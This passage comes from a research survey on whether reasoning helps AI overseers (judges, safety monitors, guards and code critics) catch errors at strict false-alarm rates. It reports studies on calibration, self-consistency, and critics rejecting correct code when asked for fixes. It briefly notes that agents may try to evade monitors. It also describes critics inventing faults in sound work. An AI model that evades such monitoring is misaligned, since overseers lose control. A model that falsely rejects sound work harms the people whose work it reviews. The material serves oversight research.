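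Neither experiment shows how reasoning affects false alarms. A monitor sees one action at a time and must decide whether it is bad enough to flag. Reasoning can improve a choice between two responses while lowering the catch rate at a very low false alarm rate, as it did for Chegini's safety classifier.

### Finding the first wrong step

A judge can also reject a flawed solution for a bad reason. *ProcessBench* (2024), a test of error detection in mathematics, makes this harder by requiring the overseer to locate the error. The overseer receives a problem and a solution with numbered steps, and must give the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if every step is right. A wrong step may contain a miscalculation, an invalid deduction or a misunderstood concept. The overseer reports only the earliest error because later steps are hard to classify. For example, in Carol's problem, a fourth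 step that subtracted 12% from 100% would be correct arithmetic on a wrong number.

An overseer can identify the faulty step without understanding the mistake. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a critic that found the faulty step in a problem about handshakes but then changed the answer to 22, when it should have been 12. To address this, the paper counts an error as found only if the critic also supplies a correction that leads to a valid solution.

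Checking every step has a cost on long solutions, because each step is another chance for a false alarm. Suppose an overseer wrongly objects to 2% of sound steps, independently of one another. It will then object to a completely sound 20-step solution with probability

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

Locating the error also gets harder in longer solutions. Suppose the only error is in step 15, and the overseer recognises it 90% of the time but has a 2% chance of wrongly flagging each correct step. It must pass the first 14 steps without a false alarm, so it identifies the right step only 0.98¹⁴ × 0.9 ≈ 68% of the time. The overseer's mistakes are probably not independent in practice, which could make these numbers better or worse, but a procedure that works on a five-line solution may raise far too many false alarms on a hundred-line one.

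Some steps also can't be checked by reasoning alone. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model asked how many years separate the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope from 2025. The model writes that the telescope launched in 1992 and computes 2025 − 1992. The subtraction follows from that date, but the telescope actually launched in 1990. An overseer that doesn't know the launch date won't find the error, however many times it rechecks the logic.

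Their error detector therefore checks factual claims and logical steps differently. A language model first separates the steps that make a checkable claim from remarks such as "let us consider this approach", and identifies which earlier steps each claim relies on. The detector then searches the web for evidence on each factual claim. If it finds conflicting evidence or none, it flags the claim and leaves the decision to a person. This catches more false claims but will also flag obscure true ones. For logical steps, the detector translates the premises and conclusion into formulas and passes them to Z3, a program that can determine whether the conclusion follows from the premises.

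### Judging translations and summaries

Judging translations and summaries takes less calculation. A judge may have to check a name in a summary against the article, but much of the job is assessing whether a text reads well or covers what matters. In *DeepSeek vs. o3-mini*, Larionov, Takeshita and colleagues (2025) measured how closely models' ratings agreed with human ones, using correlations where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

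One of their comparisons used a single model, OpenAI's o3-mini, and varied how much it reasoned. The extra reasoning made no visible difference on two sets of summaries. On summaries of news articles, the average correlation with human ratings was 0.335 at low effort and 0.337 at high effort. On the second set, the figures were 0.645 and 0.644. For translations, more effort generally brought the model's ratings closer to human ones, particularly from English to German and from Chinese to English.

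Their other comparisons were between different models. Each row below gives the reasoning model's correlation for summaries first, then that of its closest non-reasoning counterpart:

| Models | Average over four qualities | Factual consistency only | Second set of summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 (685 billion parameters) | 0.351, 0.399 | 0.565, 0.331 | 0.583, 0.630 |
| R1-trained Llama and Llama 3.3 (70 billion) | 0.315, 0.375 | 0.228, 0.293 | 0.556, 0.624 |
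| R1-trained Qwen and Qwen2.5 (32 billion) | 0.355, 0.393 | 0.540, 0.449 | 0.564, 0.619 |
| R1-trained Llama and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 0.174, 0.228 | 0.251, 0.312 | 0.368, 0.488 |
| o3-mini (high effort) and GPT-4o-mini (sizes not public) | 0.337, 0.346 | 0.242, 0.430 | 0.644, 0.634 |

The non-reasoning model did better in nine of ten comparisons, excluding factual consistency. The smallest reasoning model did worst.

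Factual consistency is the quality that most resembles error detection, because the judge has to check the summary's claims against the article. DeepSeek-R1 and the 32-billion-parameter model judged it much better than their non-reasoning counterparts, which fits the results on mathematics and code. But the other three reasoning models did worse than theirs, so the benefit depends heavily on the model.

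Translation gave equally mixed results. From English to German, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had a correlation of 0.364, lower than DeepSeek-V3's 0.490. At 32 billion parameters, the reasoning model also had a lower correlation than the non-reasoning model, 0.388 compared with 0.521. But o3-mini at high effort reached 0.577, well above GPT-4o-mini's 0.410.

These gaps don't isolate the effect of reasoning, because training a model to reason changes more than whether it writes a chain of thought, and o3-mini differs from GPT-4o-mini in other ways too. The non-reasoning models also wrote more than a verdict, since the translation prompt told every model to list the errors it found before scoring, and the summary prompt asked for explanations. The table is better evidence that a free-form chain of thought adds little to a structured one than that judges should answer without reasoning first.

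Larionov and colleagues also found that in all but one of the reasoning models, longer reasoning tended to go with smaller errors in rating translations. The correlation went the other way for doctors, but in both cases differences between the items could produce it. For instance, a translation with several plain mistakes might give the model more to write about and also be easier to rate.

### Telling a reasoning model to think

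Most leading models now reason by default, so telling them to "think step by step" can add less. *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Wharton School, measured the effect of that instruction. Models answered 198 very difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, 25 times each, after being told either to answer directly or to think step by step. The models were not checking anyone's work, but many overseers' prompts include the same instruction.

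Among models that don't reason by default, the instruction raised average accuracy by 13.5 percentage points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GPT-4o-mini's gain of 4.4 points was not statistically significant. Among reasoning models, o3-mini gained 2.9 points and o4-mini 3.1, while Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 3.3. The reasoning models took 20% to 80% longer to answer.

Even the gains for non-reasoning models depend on the comparison prompt. When Meincke and colleagues neither asked the models to "think step by step" nor forbade them to reason, many wrote out some reasoning anyway. Part of the apparent benefit of "think step by step" therefore comes from comparing it with a prompt that forbade useful reasoning.

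Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash also became less consistent with the step-by-step prompt, which their average scores don't show. The share of questions they answered correctly in all 25 attempts fell by 17.2 and 13.1 points, respectively. A model's average can rise while this share falls. Suppose a model gets one question right in 5 of 25 attempts and another in all 25, and reasoning changes these scores to 15 and 23. Its average accuracy rises from 60% to 76%, but it no longer gets either question right every time. That might be acceptable for a judge that ranks essays, but going from 25 out of 25 to 23 out of 25 would be a serious loss for a monitor that must block every attempt to delete a customer database.

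### Monitors with more time to think

Monitors have had less of this kind of testing than judges. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025), a paper on monitors that read an AI agent's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, still listed giving the monitor more computation as an idea for future work. It also warned that a monitor's accuracy isn't enough to show whether it would prevent harm, because an agent or an attacker may be trying to evade it.

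In the safety column of Jayarao and colleagues' results, the closest comparison that holds the model fixed, reasoning added nothing for two models and less than 4 points for the third. The second pass of Anthropic's monitor doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning effort, because its instructions about caution changed too. To do that, a developer would have to vary only how long the monitor reasons and compare catch rates at the same false alarm rate.

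The effect probably varies between monitoring tasks. A monitor can spot a rude email to a customer without tracing anything, but to catch a script that copies a password into a variable, renames the variable twice and sends it to an outside server, it has to follow the password through each line, much as a verifier follows a calculation.

### Why does reasoning help less with images?

In *Humanity’s First Exam*, Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that are easy for people and tested leading models on them. One question asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts. But those five averaged 85.8% when a model had to answer all four variants of a question correctly every time.

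Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less there than on text and symbolic tasks. For example, another question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. A chain of thought can help the model keep track of which letter comes third, but if the model has misperceived a green letter as blue, more reasoning won't correct the mistake. The model will reason from the wrong colour, as in Zhang's experiments on overlapping shapes.

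The researchers chose questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so the 73% doesn't estimate how often models' errors are visual in ordinary use. The difference in how much reasoning helped is more useful to anyone building an overseer.

A model might do better if it could inspect an image again instead of only reasoning further about it. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) gave models tools for inspecting scientific images and running code, then asked 161 questions three times each. Models often answered wrongly even after inspecting an image at length. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol 59%, though Claude used its tools 3.6 times as often. Because these are different models, Claude may have needed more inspection to see as much, so the result doesn't show that inspection was useless to it.

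### What do the gains have in common?

The medical evidence suggests that deliberation should help most when first verdicts are often wrong and the evidence needed to correct them is available. Jayarao and colleagues' results show that frequent errors alone are not enough. Without reasoning, the 1.7-billion-parameter judge was right on 72% of safety pairs and 66% of mathematics and code pairs, so it had plenty of room to improve on both. Reasoning added 0.1 percentage points on safety and 21 on mathematics and code.

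Reasoning can help only where the model has room to improve. On ordinary chat, the largest model was right 95% of the time without reasoning and gained only a point with it. The model also has to be capable of the check. On chat pairs with subtle differences, the smallest model did slightly worse than chance with or without reasoning, while the largest gained 19 points from reasoning.

In mathematics and code, unlike in safety, the verdict follows from the text in front of the judge through steps that the model can carry out one at a time. This isn't true of the Hubble example, where the missing piece is a fact, or of the neon sign, where it is in the image. For judging whether a summary reads well, there may be no sequence of steps that leads to the answer. On this account, the prediction should be amended slightly to require that the evidence be in view and that using it take more steps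 than the model can manage in a direct verdict.

The Wharton results also support the prediction that a bare instruction to think carefully adds little, at least for models that already reason.

Many overseers have to answer both kinds of question about the same item. For example, before a monitor lets an agent clean up old branches, it must work out which branches the command would delete and then decide whether the user meant those. More reasoning should help with the first question but may not help with the second, because the user's request was ambiguous and reasoning can't recover what it left out.

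## Why can reasoning make an overseer's mistakes more confident?

Reasoning can raise an overseer's accuracy and still make it a worse monitor. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini and colleagues found this on two tasks. In safety detection, a model decided whether a user's message or an AI's reply was safe. In hallucination detection, it read a question, a source text and an AI's answer, then decided whether the answer contained anything the source didn't support.

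The researchers tested eleven models with reasoning on and off. Five were ordinary language models from the Llama and Qwen families, and three (QwQ-32B, K2-Think and a version of DeepSeek-R1) reason by default. The other three had extra training for the job, one Llama model to classify text as safe or unsafe and two Lynx models to detect hallucinations.

To get a score, the researchers wrote the opening of the verdict themselves and read the probability that the model's next word would be "Unsafe" rather than "Safe". With reasoning off they did this straight away, and with reasoning on they waited until the chain of thought was complete. They could then raise the threshold until the model flagged only 1% of sound items, and see how many flawed ones it still caught:

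| Overseer and task | Accuracy, direct → reasoning | Catch rate at 1% false alarms, direct → reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Trained Llama (8 billion parameters), safety | 76.9% → 80.6% | 40.0% → 13.8% |
| QwQ-32B, safety | 80.4% → 80.6% | 31.7% → 8.1% |
| QwQ-32B, hallucinations | 81.4% → 85.8% | 51.8% → 39.2% |
| Lynx (8 billion), hallucinations | 71.9% → 83.0% | 46.5% → 35.4% |
| Lynx (70 billion), hallucinations | 76.4% → 86.5% | 56.0% → 52.7% |

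Across 19 comparisons, one for each model on each task it attempted, reasoning raised average accuracy in 16 but lowered the average catch rate at a 1% false-alarm rate in all 19.

The accuracy figures use a threshold of 0.5, at which the trained Llama model with reasoning caught 76.9% of unsafe texts but also flagged 15.3% of safe ones. Few services could tolerate that many false alarms. Its gain in accuracy is also misleading, because reasoning lowered the area under its curve, which measures how well it separates safe from unsafe texts across thresholds, from 0.884 to 0.855. The version without reasoning was less accurate because 0.5 was a worse threshold for it.

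By contrast, reasoning improved the smaller Lynx model overall, raising the area under its curve from 0.843 to 0.876. At a 5% false alarm rate, the model caught slightly more errors with reasoning (60.5%) than without it (59.0%). Reasoning hurt its performance only when the limit on false alarms was very strict.

### From 9% to 99% "unsafe"

To see where the confidence came from, Chegini and colleagues interrupted the reasoning after each word or piece of a word and read the score at that point. In one example, a Llama model without special training judged a harmless message. Its score rose from 9% "unsafe" to 99% over the chain of thought, although the model had received no new evidence, only its own text.

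Suppose a programmer asks how to kill a child process, which means stopping a program that another program started, and an AI monitor judges whether the message is safe. If the monitor's chain of thought begins by noting that the message mentions killing a child, the monitor becomes more likely to answer "unsafe". It might then say that such requests can lead to serious harm and conclude that the message violates the rules. By then the verdict is almost certain to be "unsafe", because any other verdict would contradict the text before it.

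The researchers also averaged the scores over all false alarms and found the same rise on both tasks. This average is weaker evidence than it looks, because they picked items that the model ended up flagging, so any item that started below 50% had to rise. The score may have risen just as steeply on texts that really were unsafe.

Reasoning also removed many false alarms. At the default threshold, the same untrained Llama model wrongly flagged 1,095 safe texts when it answered directly. With reasoning, it cleared 705 of them but wrongly flagged 63 others, leaving 453. It must also have missed more unsafe texts, since its average accuracy fell from 80.0% to 77.7%. The remaining false alarms cause the trouble at strict thresholds because so many of them have scores close to 100%.

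### Why does no threshold work?

Suppose two overseers each score the same 10 harmful and 100 harmless messages:

| | Direct verdicts | Verdicts after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of the 10 harmful messages | 0.92, 0.88, 0.81, 0.74, 0.69, 0.58, 0.44, 0.41, 0.36, 0.30 | 0.999, 0.997, 0.99, 0.99, 0.98, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.04, 0.02 |
| Highest scores among the 100 harmless messages | 0.78, 0.66, then ten between 0.51 and 0.65 | 0.999, 0.998, 0.99, 0.97, then none above 0.10 |
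| Flag everything above 0.5 | 6 caught, 12 false alarms | 8 caught, 4 false alarms |
| Allow only one false alarm | 5 caught | 1 caught |

At the ordinary threshold, the reasoning overseer is better in both respects. But limiting it to one false alarm requires a threshold above 0.998, and only one harmful message scores that high. The direct overseer meets the same limit with a threshold just above 0.66 and catches five harmful messages.

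High scores do harm only when false alarms rank above real errors. If reasoning pushed every score toward 0 or 1 but kept the items in the same order, a developer could choose a more extreme threshold and catch the same errors with no more false alarms.

Results on XSTest, one of the real test sets, look much like the invented example. With reasoning, the trained Llama model caught 97.4% of the unsafe texts at the default threshold, with a false alarm rate of 17.9%. At a 1% false alarm rate, it caught none with reasoning and 78.2% without. At 5%, it caught only 2.6% with reasoning.

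The drop from 40.0% to 13.8% is the largest of the 19, and the model's special training helped cause it. Before that training, the same Llama model caught 31.8% of unsafe texts without reasoning and 29.5% with it, a drop of about 2 points. The training examples included written reasoning, and they improved the direct verdicts while making those given after reasoning much worse at this threshold. The three models that reason by default had no such training and still lost 18 to 24 points on safety, so training can't be the whole cause.

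### When does reasoning win even at 1%?

Reasoning helped a lot in some cases, which the averages don't show. On CovidQA, a set of COVID-19 questions with source texts, QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of unsupported answers with reasoning and 26.6% without, both at a 1% false alarm rate. Chegini and colleagues point out that with reasoning the model wrongly flagged only 2.4% of sound answers even at its default threshold. Few of its false alarms were confident, so the threshold didn't have to rise far to bring the rate down to 1%.

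Reasoning helped on CovidQA for all three models that reason by default and for the two largest ordinary models. It hurt the three smaller ordinary models and both Lynx models. This partly fits the account of where reasoning helps, since the evidence is in the source text and a capable model can compare it with the answer claim by claim. But reasoning hurt the Lynx models even though they were trained for this job, so the type of task alone doesn't determine whether reasoning helps.

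### Three possible remedies

The first possibility is to ask the model how confident it is. Chegini and colleagues had QwQ-32B state a confidence from 0 to 100 along with its safety verdict, and compared this with the score from the verdict word. The table gives catch rates at 1% false alarms:

| | Direct | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Score from the verdict word | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Stated confidence | 10.0% | 15.5% |

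Reasoning improved stated confidence, but the verdict-word score without reasoning was still about twice as good. The researchers suggest that stated confidence is too coarse. If a model gives a confidence of 95 to 4% of safe texts and most unsafe ones, a developer who wants a 1% false alarm rate can't flag any text scored 95, and so misses most of the unsafe ones.

The second remedy is an instruction to call a text unsafe only if the model is at least 90% certain. On one set of user messages, this raised QwQ-32B's catch rate at 1% false alarms from 21.5% to 40.1% with reasoning, and K2-Think's from 35.9% to 55.0%. Verdicts given without reasoning improved less but were still better overall. The false alarm rate was 1% before and after, so the instruction must have changed which texts scored highest rather than simply shifting the threshold. One plausible reason is that a reasoning model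 reaches its verdict during the chain of thought, before the score is taken. If the instruction leads it to conclude "safe" in doubtful cases, those cases score near 0 instead of near 1.

The third remedy is to average the two scores. A harmless message that scores 0.99 after reasoning and 0.30 directly gets 0.65, while a harmful one that scores 0.99 and 0.80 gets 0.90, so the harmful message ranks higher. On CovidQA, averaging raised QwQ-32B's catch rate to 79.2%, better than either mode alone. On safety, the average was about as good as direct verdicts at a 1% false alarm rate for the five ordinary models, and its accuracy was within a point of the better mode's. A direct verdict is only one word, so a developer who already pays for reasoning can add one at little extra cost.

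### Is one chain of thought a fair test?

A model can write many different chains of thought about the same item. Chegini and colleagues read each score after one of them, by which time the model had usually committed itself. The score therefore leaves out the chance that another chain would have ended differently. The model's overall probability of saying "unsafe" is an average over all the chains it might write:

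P(unsafe) = Σ P(chain) × P(unsafe after that chain)

Suppose 30% of a model's chains of reasoning about a message end in a confident "unsafe" and the rest in a confident "safe". Averaged over the chains, the model's probability of "unsafe" is about 30%, but a score from a single chain will be near 0 or 1. Some of the overconfidence may therefore come from researchers taking the score from only one chain.

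How much averaging helps depends on whether the false alarms are random. If an overseer confidently flags each harmless message in 5% of chains and each harmful one in 80%, no threshold on a single chain's score will help. But if it writes five chains and flags a message only when at least three of them end in a flag, its false alarm rate falls to about 0.1% and its catch rate rises to 94%. If the overseer instead flags the same 5% of harmless messages every time, its false alarm rate stays at 5% however many chains it writes.

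Evidence from a specialised safety monitor, or *guard*, suggests that many errors are of the second kind. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that resampling a reasoning guard's chain of thought five times changed only 2.5% of its verdicts on text. Averaging can do little to correct verdicts that stay the same across samples. But 2.5% is large compared with a false alarm rate of 1%, so if many of the unstable verdicts were false alarms, averaging could still make a noticeable difference at a strict threshold.

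### Does agreement between chains reveal errors?

Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, compared one chain with several on questions about images. They scored each answer's confidence in two ways, by the probability of the words in one answer and by how many of ten sampled answers agreed. They then measured how well each score ranked right answers above wrong ones, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance. The results for Qwen3-VL-8B, answering directly and then with a chain of thought, were:

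| Questions | Accuracy | Ranking by answer probability | Ranking by agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breeds of pets | 79% → 76% | 0.71 → 0.23 | 0.53 → 0.26 |
| General knowledge | 56% → 52% | 0.53 → 0.24 | 0.44 → 0.48 |
| Expert-level subjects | 38% → 46% | 0.45 → 0.12 | 0.11 → 0.43 |
| Mathematics | 64% → 70% | 0.43 → 0.22 | 0.35 → 0.68 |

Reasoning made answer probability a much worse guide to whether an answer was correct on all four sets, including the two where it improved accuracy. Agreement among sampled answers became a better guide on three of the four. The exception was pet breeds, which the model has to recognise by sight, so every chain of reasoning may start from the same misperception.

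Much of the model's confidence came from having already written its answer down. Welch and colleagues took finished chains of reasoning on the general-knowledge questions, blanked out every mention of the model's answer, and recalculated the probability of that answer. The ranking score rose from 0.14 to 0.48, almost back to the 0.50 that the model had without reasoning. Blanking out the same number of random words raised it only to 0.21. Reasoning could also worsen the rankings without inflating confidence, by correcting the easy errors, which had low confidence to begin with, and leaving the deep misconceptions, which are harder to spot. But that can't explain the rise in this experiment, because the blanking left the answers, and so the errors, unchanged.

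Averaging also has limits. Althoubi (2026) measured them in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* by switching reasoning on and off in two Qwen3 models. Each model answered mathematics, science and general questions eight times each. For each question, Althoubi calculated the probability that two randomly chosen wrong answers were the same. If three of four wrong answers match, for example, then 3 of the 6 possible pairs match, so the probability is 50%. This probability was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. On one mathematics test, it rose from 38% to 51% for the smaller model.

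A majority vote discards wrong answers when they differ from one another, but a wrong answer can win if it is repeated often enough. This matters for a critic that has to say what the fault is, or a judge that has to find the first wrong step. Measuring whether wrong answers agree doesn't apply to a yes-or-no monitor, because there is only one possible wrong answer.

On the main mathematics test, voting (taking the most common of eight answers) still closed about a quarter of the gap between a single answer's accuracy and 100%, with or without reasoning. Althoubi also tried weighting the votes by confidence, but none of the 280 combinations of weighting method, model and test significantly beat a plain vote. For the smaller Qwen3 model, a formula combining six signs of correctness counted a high answer probability as a sign of error when reasoning was on and as a sign of correctness when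 it was off. This reversal didn't occur in the larger model.

Althoubi found that agreement predicted correctness slightly less well with reasoning than without, whereas Welch and colleagues mostly found the opposite. The tests differ in too many ways to say why. But agreement remained useful in both, so a developer who wants a confidence score from a reasoning overseer should probably count how many of its chains reach the same verdict. Five chains allow only six possible counts, which may be too few to reach a 1% false alarm rate. None of these experiments measured how many errors overseers catch at a 1% false alarm rate after averaging. Researchers could measure this by giving Chegini's texts to the same models again with, say, 20 chains for each text.

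### What happens to a judge's range of scores?

A judge that scores work from 1 to 9 assigns a probability to each score, but most users see only the most likely one. Suppose it gives response A a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and response B a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 5. Both get a 7, but their average scores, 7.4 for A and 6.2 for B, show that the judge prefers A.

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested whether these averages are worth using. Across four judges and several ways of asking, the average was more accurate than the likeliest score in 92 of 120 cases. A chain of thought destroyed much of the advantage. When GPT-4o scored responses one at a time, the standard deviation of its scores was about 0.8 points without a chain of thought and 0.3 with one. For Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model,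 the effect on accuracy was large:

| Llama-3.1-8B scoring one response at a time | With a chain of thought | Direct |
|---|---|---|
| Likeliest score | 69.6% | 72.2% |
| Average score | 72.7% | 79.3% |

GPT-4o's accuracy hardly depended on the chain of thought, at 87.4% with it and 88.0% without when using the average.

These results seem to conflict with those of Jayarao and colleagues, whose judges improved greatly with reasoning on the same collection of test pairs. The difference is probably due to the kind of reasoning. Wang and colleagues asked for a brief explanation before the score, from models that don't reason by default, while Jayarao's judges were trained to reason in long chains of thought. Writing a sentence or two may commit a judge to a score without giving it enough room to check a calculation. When Wang's smaller judges had to choose the better of two responses instead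 of scoring them, they usually did better with a chain of thought than without one.

The narrower range doesn't mean that the judge has become more certain overall. Its total variance has two parts:

total variance = average variance within a chain + variance between chains

Wang and colleagues measured only the first part, because they generated one chain per judgment. If different chains lead to different scores, the missing uncertainty is in the second part, and averaging several chains would recover it. They note that they didn't test this. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) describes a simple version of this averaging, in which a judge scores each response eight times and the response with the highest average wins.

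### Do newer guards need a chain of thought?

Research from 2026 generally supports the view that written reasoning adds little to safety verdicts, though it doesn't replicate Chegini's result at a 1% false alarm rate. *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) tested Gemini, Claude and GPT models on spotting messages designed to manipulate an AI. At a threshold of 0.5, every model had a higher F1 score, which combines the catch rate with the share of flags that are right, with thinking off. Thinking was limited to 1,024 tokens for Gemini and Claude and to the "low" effort setting for GPT, so longer reasoning might have done better.

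*Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) suggests why a guard's chain of thought may not change its verdict. The guard writes the chain from the message alone, so the chain adds no information. It could still help by making the answer easier to work out, as it does in mathematics. But developers often train guards on explanations written to support a known verdict, which teaches the guard to justify its first impression. If that impression is wrong, the chain of thought will tend to support it anyway.

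On this account, reasoning makes little difference in a trained guard, whereas in Chegini's example a chain of thought changed a correct verdict to a wrong one. Both can happen. The untrained Llama model reversed 768 of its verdicts on safe texts when it reasoned, far more than one would expect if it were only justifying its first impression. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) found that when models decided whether to refuse a request, their decisions hardly varied after the first fifth of the reasoning, however it continued. Turning thinking on mostly exchanged one kind of error for another. Three of the four models complied with too many harmful requests, while the fourth refused too many harmless ones.

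*RealGuard* (2026) reports a more favourable result for a guard that uses *latent reasoning*, which means it carries out extra steps in its internal numerical states instead of writing them down. This guard beat guards trained to give only a verdict by 1.2 to 2.1 points of F1, and it also beat guards trained to write explanations. More computation may therefore help with safety even where written reasoning doesn't, but the differences in F1 are small and don't show how the guard performs when few false alarms are allowed.

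### Does reasoning improve calibration?

Chegini and colleagues summarise two papers from 2025 that appear to disagree. Yoon and colleagues found that reasoning improves calibration on average, while Mei and colleagues found that reasoning models often remain overconfident and sometimes get worse as they reason more deeply. Remaining overconfident is compatible with better calibration. If a model is right 70% of the time and reasoning lowers its average confidence from 90% to 80%, it is better calibrated but still overconfident.

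The disagreement about deeper reasoning is harder to resolve. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) supports Yoon's position. On tasks with several correct solutions, models that wrote longer chains of reasoning stated lower confidence, while those that wrote short ones stayed overconfident. But problem difficulty could explain this correlation, as it could the one between doctors' time and errors, so forcing a model to write more wouldn't necessarily lower its confidence.

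The answer also depends on which kind of confidence researchers measure. On the same task, reasoning made QwQ-32B's stated confidence more useful at a strict threshold but its verdict-word score less useful. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, found that a model's stated confidence was a much better predictor of whether it would later stand by its answer or decline to answer than of whether the answer was right. Calibrated probabilities taken from the model's output followed correctness more closely than stated confidence did.

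A monitor that has to meet a strict limit on false alarms needs scores that rank items correctly, especially among the highest scores. Good calibration doesn't guarantee this. An overseer that reports 95% confidence in every verdict and is right 95% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which 5% are wrong, so no threshold can separate its false alarms from its real catches.

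### When the model under review reasons

An overseer may also find errors harder to detect when the model being checked reasons, because some overseers look for signs of uncertainty in that model's output. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, give the example of a model that wrongly answered that the Earth is closest to the Sun during the summer. A detector gave this answer a high hallucination score when the model answered directly, but only an average score when the model gave the same answer after a chain of thought.

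The researchers measured the effect on three sets of multiple-choice questions. For each one, they calculated how often a right answer had a more confident probability pattern than a wrong one, where guessing would give 50%. For Llama-3.1-8B the results were:

| Questions | Accuracy, direct → chain of thought | Right answer ranked above wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| School science | 90.5% → 97.7% | 86% → 77% |
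| Common sense | 90.2% → 95.0% | 80% → 75% |
| Academic and professional subjects | 80.8% → 91.6% | 80% → 76% |

The model made fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones were harder to tell from its correct answers. This is a good trade-off for most purposes. On the academic questions, errors fell from 19.2% of answers to 8.4%. Unless the detector had previously caught more than 56% of errors, fewer would now get through even if it caught none.

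This trade-off is worse for a developer who relies on the detector to catch rare, serious errors, or who assumes that it works as well on a reasoning model as on the model used to test it. Cheng and colleagues also found that sophisticated detectors, which examine a model's internal states, lost their usual advantage over simpler ones. Detectors that compare several of a model's answers to the same question were affected least.

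## Do requests for explanations and fixes make critics invent faults?

A critic has to describe a fault as well as flag it, so developers often ask for an explanation and a corrected version along with the verdict. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, found that these requests can make a model reject far more correct work. One might expect them to make the critic more careful, since it can't properly explain or fix a fault that doesn't exist.

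Jin and Chen took more than 700 short Python tasks from three public test sets, HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs, and paired a correct program with a buggy one for each task. Five models read the task description and one program at a time, without running it. The researchers compared three prompts:

- The *verdict prompt* asked only whether the program met the requirement, yes or no.
- The *explanation prompt* asked for the verdict and then a short explanation.
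- The *fix prompt* asked for the verdict and, if the answer was no, an explanation and a corrected program.

The paper counts accepting a program as the positive result, so its "false negatives" are correct programs that a model rejected. For an overseer looking for errors, these are false alarms, and the paper's "false positives" are missed bugs.

GPT-4o reacted most strongly. On MBPP, it wrongly rejected 184 of about 510 correct programs with the verdict prompt and 451 with the fix prompt. The number of buggy programs it accepted fell from 19 to about zero. On the 164 pairs from HumanEval, the results for the verdict, explanation and fix prompts, in that order, were:

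| Model | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Discrimination (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% → 100% → 100% | 26% → 59% → 73% | 2.6, then undefined |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% → 99% → 99% | 26% → 34% → 36% | 2.6 → 2.7 → 2.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 91% → 93% → 95% | 26% → 23% → 34% | 2.0 → 2.2 → 2.0 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 93% → 85% → 95% | 36% → 31% → 49% | 1.9 → 1.5 → 1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83% → 93% → 94% | 57% → 87% → 84% | 0.8 → 0.4 → 0.5 |

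The fix prompt led to a higher false alarm rate than the verdict prompt in all 15 combinations of model and test set. The explanation prompt led to a higher rate than the verdict prompt in eight combinations, a lower rate in six and the same rate in one. Mistral gave fewer false alarms with the explanation prompt on all three test sets, but it also missed about twice as many bugs on HumanEval.

### Stricter, or worse at telling good from bad?

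With the fix prompt, Claude mainly became stricter. Its d′ rose from 2.6 to 2.9 because it missed four buggy programs with the verdict prompt but only one with the fix prompt. If it had missed two with the fix prompt, its d′ would have stayed at 2.6. On MBPP, which has about three times as many programs, its d′ was about 1.3 with either prompt.

On HumanEval, the explanation prompt seems to have made Llama worse at telling faulty code from correct code. If the prompt had only lowered Llama's threshold for calling code faulty, a catch rate of 93% would have come with a false alarm rate of about 77%, but the actual rate was 87%. The loss may not be general, because on MBPP Llama's d′ was about 1.1 with the verdict prompt and 1.3 with the explanation prompt.

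GPT-4o's d′ is undefined for two of the prompts because the model caught every bug with them. With a common correction that counts zero misses as half a miss, its d′ falls from 2.6 to about 2.1 under the fix prompt, but this result depends heavily on the correction.

### What faults did the models report?

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations that models gave for rejecting correct programs. Nearly half (48.2%) made a broad claim that the logic was wrong, often without naming an input on which the program would fail. Another 14.1% added a requirement that the task didn't state. For example, a critic might reject a correct averaging function because it doesn't round the result. Claims of mistakes at boundaries, such as confusing < with ≤, made up 13.2%, and misreadings of the task 11.7%. Complaints about style or speed were rare.

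Some of these rejections may have been justified. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) describes a few programs that passed their tests but were wrong, so the models were right to reject them. Jin and Chen acknowledge that a task description can have more than one reasonable reading. Such cases can't explain why GPT-4o rejected more than twice as many programs when only the prompt changed.

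A critic can also correctly reject a program but misidentify the bug. When GPT-4o rightly rejected a buggy HumanEval program, its explanation named the right type of bug only 59% of the time, as graded by GPT-4o itself. A programmer who followed a wrong explanation might change the wrong part of the program.

### The verdict came before the explanation

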